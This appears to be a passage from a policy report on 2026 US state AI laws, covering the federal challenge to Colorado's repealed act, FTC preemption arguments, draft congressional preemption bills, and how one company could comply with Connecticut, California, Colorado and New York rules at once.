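Informal pressure has worked better, at least in Republican states. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, reports that a Utah bill modeled on the California and New York frontier laws stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". The Florida House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, and the speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis, also a Republican, replied that the federal government was not acting.

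### What happened to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive American law on algorithmic discrimination, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It required disclosures and steps to reduce risk for AI that influenced decisions about education, jobs, finance, health care and housing, much as Maroney's SB 2 would have in Connecticut.

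Colorado's AI act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop it before its June 30 start date. On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

In its statement, the Justice Department argued that Colorado had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in results between groups such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes the claim as being that the act both compelled and authorized discrimination. The department did not rely on either of the two grounds that the order suggests.

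No court appears to have ruled on that claim. On May 14, 20 days after the department's motion, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a weaker version. The new law requires companies to tell people when they use AI to influence an important decision about those people's jobs, schooling, housing or banking. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), which is not a reliable source, the new law starts in January 2027 and drops mandatory bias audits.

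The lawsuit probably hastened the change but was not the only cause. Levy attributes the weakening to pressure from Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who, like Lamont, had worried about the burden on companies.

Colorado also ended up with notice rules, but they cover more kinds of decisions than Connecticut's. The New Haven landlord with the scoring program would have to tell applicants about it if the apartments were in Denver, but the Act does not require this in New Haven.

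If SB 2 had become law in 2025, Connecticut law would have imposed a duty much like the one the Justice Department challenged. Lamont's veto threats may therefore have spared the state a lawsuit.

### Whether Connecticut is a target

By early December 2026, the federal government did not appear to have sued Connecticut over the Act, withheld money because of it or singled it out for criticism. Trump's order does not mention Connecticut, but this shows little because he signed it before SB 5 existed. Pluribus News reports that NetChoice told legislators in March that passing the bill "creates significant risk for Connecticut" and advised them to wait for the federal framework. However, NetChoice opposed the bill, and its warning applies to any state with an AI law.

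The Commerce Department could still put the Act on its list. The order tells the department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. Most of the Act's rules for business require disclosure. Of these, the warning label for social media seems the most open to a constitutional challenge, given the rulings on similar labels.

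The FTC's proposal also fits the Act poorly. The FTC argues that a company may deceive its customers if it distorts an AI system's answers to pursue an undisclosed ideological aim. It says a state law that pushes companies to do so is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that federal law overrides a state law without Congress having said so, for example because nobody could obey both. Connecticut's Act prevents deception rather than requiring it, because it forbids an AI companion to claim that it is human.

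Tong and 20 other attorneys general asked the commission to drop the proposal. In their joint letter (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026), they note that the commission concedes the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. Congress did write an express preemption clause for cigarette advertising. They add that the commission's main example, Colorado's 2024 act, was no longer law. The attorneys general are defending their own powers, but they are right that a policy statement cannot override a statute. A company could still use the commission's reasoning in court, and a judge might find it persuasive.

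The Justice Department has also intervened over a much narrower law than Colorado's. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The department could therefore oppose Connecticut's Act even though the Act focuses on particular uses of AI.

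### The bills in Congress and their exceptions

Under the order, the White House's proposal to Congress will not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers, or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Bullock stresses that this limit applies only to the proposal, so the task force may still sue over a child safety law, and agencies may still withhold grants because of one. According to Levy, the White House has said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, but it could change its mind.

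The March proposal's exception for child protection laws is narrower than the order led states to expect. It would let states enforce "generally applicable" laws protecting children, The Daily Signal reported, and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. Those bans apply whether or not someone used AI, but the Act's rules on AI companions apply only to AI, so Congress could follow the proposal and still override them.

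Some federal rules might replace state ones. The White House also asked Congress to give parents control over their children's privacy settings and screen time on AI services, and to require age checks, according to K-12 Dive. Parents in Connecticut would then keep something like the controls in section 6, but the state might lose its rules against romance, flattery and guilt trips.

Two drafts go further than the White House's four-page outline. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.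 In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that four leading developers would also face audits twice a year.

This draft would most clearly threaten the Connecticut act's section on employees of frontier developers. The state could argue that protecting employees from dismissal regulates employment, not model development. The hiring notice requirements should survive because they concern how an employer uses a finished tool. The rules on AI companions are harder to classify because an operator may have to retrain its model to comply.

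Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected to the draft's freeze on state laws, and a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The 2025 proposal would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years without providing federal rules to replace them.

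Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and neither appears to have reached a floor vote. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What other states have done

States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global Market Intelligence reported. Two Republican congressmen, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, cited the same total in a letter urging the Commerce Department to list particular state laws as burdensome. In the letter, which Evans's office published, they put the increase over the previous year at almost 50%. Such a total is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because a law that orders a study can count as much as one that bans a product.

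No full count of 2026 bills exists yet, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy in June that legislators had introduced more than in 2025. Those legislators included Republicans.

| State | General rules for important decisions | Rules for named uses | Rules for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | None; SB 2 failed twice | Companions, hiring, AI-generated media, subscriptions, social media | Protection for certain employees |
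| California | Privacy regulations on automated decisions | Companions, AI-generated media, social media | SB 53 |
| Colorado | Notice law of 2026, replacing the 2024 act | Chatbots | None |
| New York | None statewide | Companions, social media; hiring tools in New York City | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
| Texas | Ban on intentional discrimination and some other deliberate misuse | State agencies' use of AI | None |
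| Utah | None | AI-generated media | None; a bill stalled in 2026 |

California has enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). California tends to pass a separate law for each subject, while Connecticut covered many subjects in Senate Bill 5.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of deliberate misuses, such as developing AI to encourage suicide. An employer whose software unintentionally disadvantages women does not violate the act, though older discrimination law still applies.

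Illinois may become the third state with broad duties for frontier developers. Its legislature passed a bill in 2026 with nearly unanimous support. The bill would require safety plans, as California and New York do, and also an independent auditor to check whether a developer follows its own policies.

Connecticut's Act covers more named uses of AI than most of these laws, but it requires less for some of those uses. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the Act's hiring rules with frameworks elsewhere that require bias audits or risk assessments.

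### One company in four states

To judge the patchwork argument, suppose a Stamford company sells a companion app to the public and a résumé-ranking tool to employers. It operates in Connecticut, California, Colorado and New York, and wants one version of each product that it can sell in all four states by the end of 2027.

| Duty | A demanding version | What remains to be done elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
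| Remind minors that the companion is AI | Connecticut: hourly, if the companion could pass for human | Hourly reminders to everyone would also meet New York's three-hour rule |
| Deal with users' ages | California: determine each user's age, or protect everyone as a child | Colorado requires an age estimate, so protecting everyone is not enough there |
| Limit minors' time | California: one hour a session and two hours a day by default | Nothing, since no state guarantees minors longer sessions |
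| Tell applicants about the hiring tool | Connecticut: a written notice with six items | Add any further items that California and Colorado require |
| Check the hiring tool for bias | New York City: an independent audit every year | California also requires a risk assessment |

The company can obey all four states at once. In most rows it can adopt the strictest rule everywhere, and an audit for New York City would also give its Connecticut customers evidence against accusations of discrimination. NetChoice's claim that state requirements "directly conflict" does not hold for these duties.

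But if a company applies California's time limits everywhere, they would also apply to a 17-year-old in Hartford, although Connecticut's legislators never voted for them. To avoid this, the company has to build separate versions and work out where each user lives.

The laws' definitions are harder to deal with than their duties. Connecticut and New York City use different tests for which hiring tools are covered, so the company's customers will need advice on both, even if they end up sending the same notice. The penalties also differ, since an injured user can sue over the companion in California but probably not in Connecticut.

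The closest thing to a conflict is between the states and the federal government. Suppose the New York audit finds that the hiring tool passes women at 56% of the men's rate, and the company adjusts the tool to narrow the gap. Under the FTC's proposed reasoning, keeping the adjustment secret could deceive employers who expect the most accurate ranking. The attorneys general reply that customers expect a lawful product, and that correcting bias in the data can make a tool more accurate. The company could avoid much of the risk by telling employers what it changed and why.

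### What the patchwork costs

Nobody appears to have published an independent estimate of the Act's cost to companies. Trump's order asserts that differing state laws are a burden but gives no figure. The $224 million estimate from the industry group Chamber of Progress was for the much stricter 2025 bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has promoted the commerce clause argument, holds stakes in AI companies.

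Those interests do not make the complaint wrong. The order's most convincing point is about startups, because legal advice costs about the same for large and small companies and so takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. For illustration, if reviewing one state's rules cost $25,000, reviewing four states' rules would cost $100,000. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with sales of $1 million, and 0.01% for a company with sales of $1 billion.

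Supporters of state laws reply that legislators copy one another, so each new law adds less work than one might expect from a count of 145. The Act largely fits this pattern. Connecticut took its thresholds for frontier developers from California's SB 53, its list of manipulative techniques closely matches Washington's, and its user threshold for marking AI-generated media is similar to California's. A company that already complies in those states has done much of what Connecticut requires.

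Despite the copied text, a lawyer has to read both versions of the list because only Connecticut's depends on intent. Connecticut could have saved companies some of this work by copying the whole clause.

The other reply is that Congress has had time to set a national standard but has not. In their letter to the FTC, the attorneys general wrote that states had acted "to fill that void". This is a good answer to anyone who wants Connecticut to wait, because a federal bill that may pass in 2029 would not protect a teenager who uses a companion app in 2027. It is less convincing for the startup, which still has to pay for four legal reviews even if Congress is to blame.
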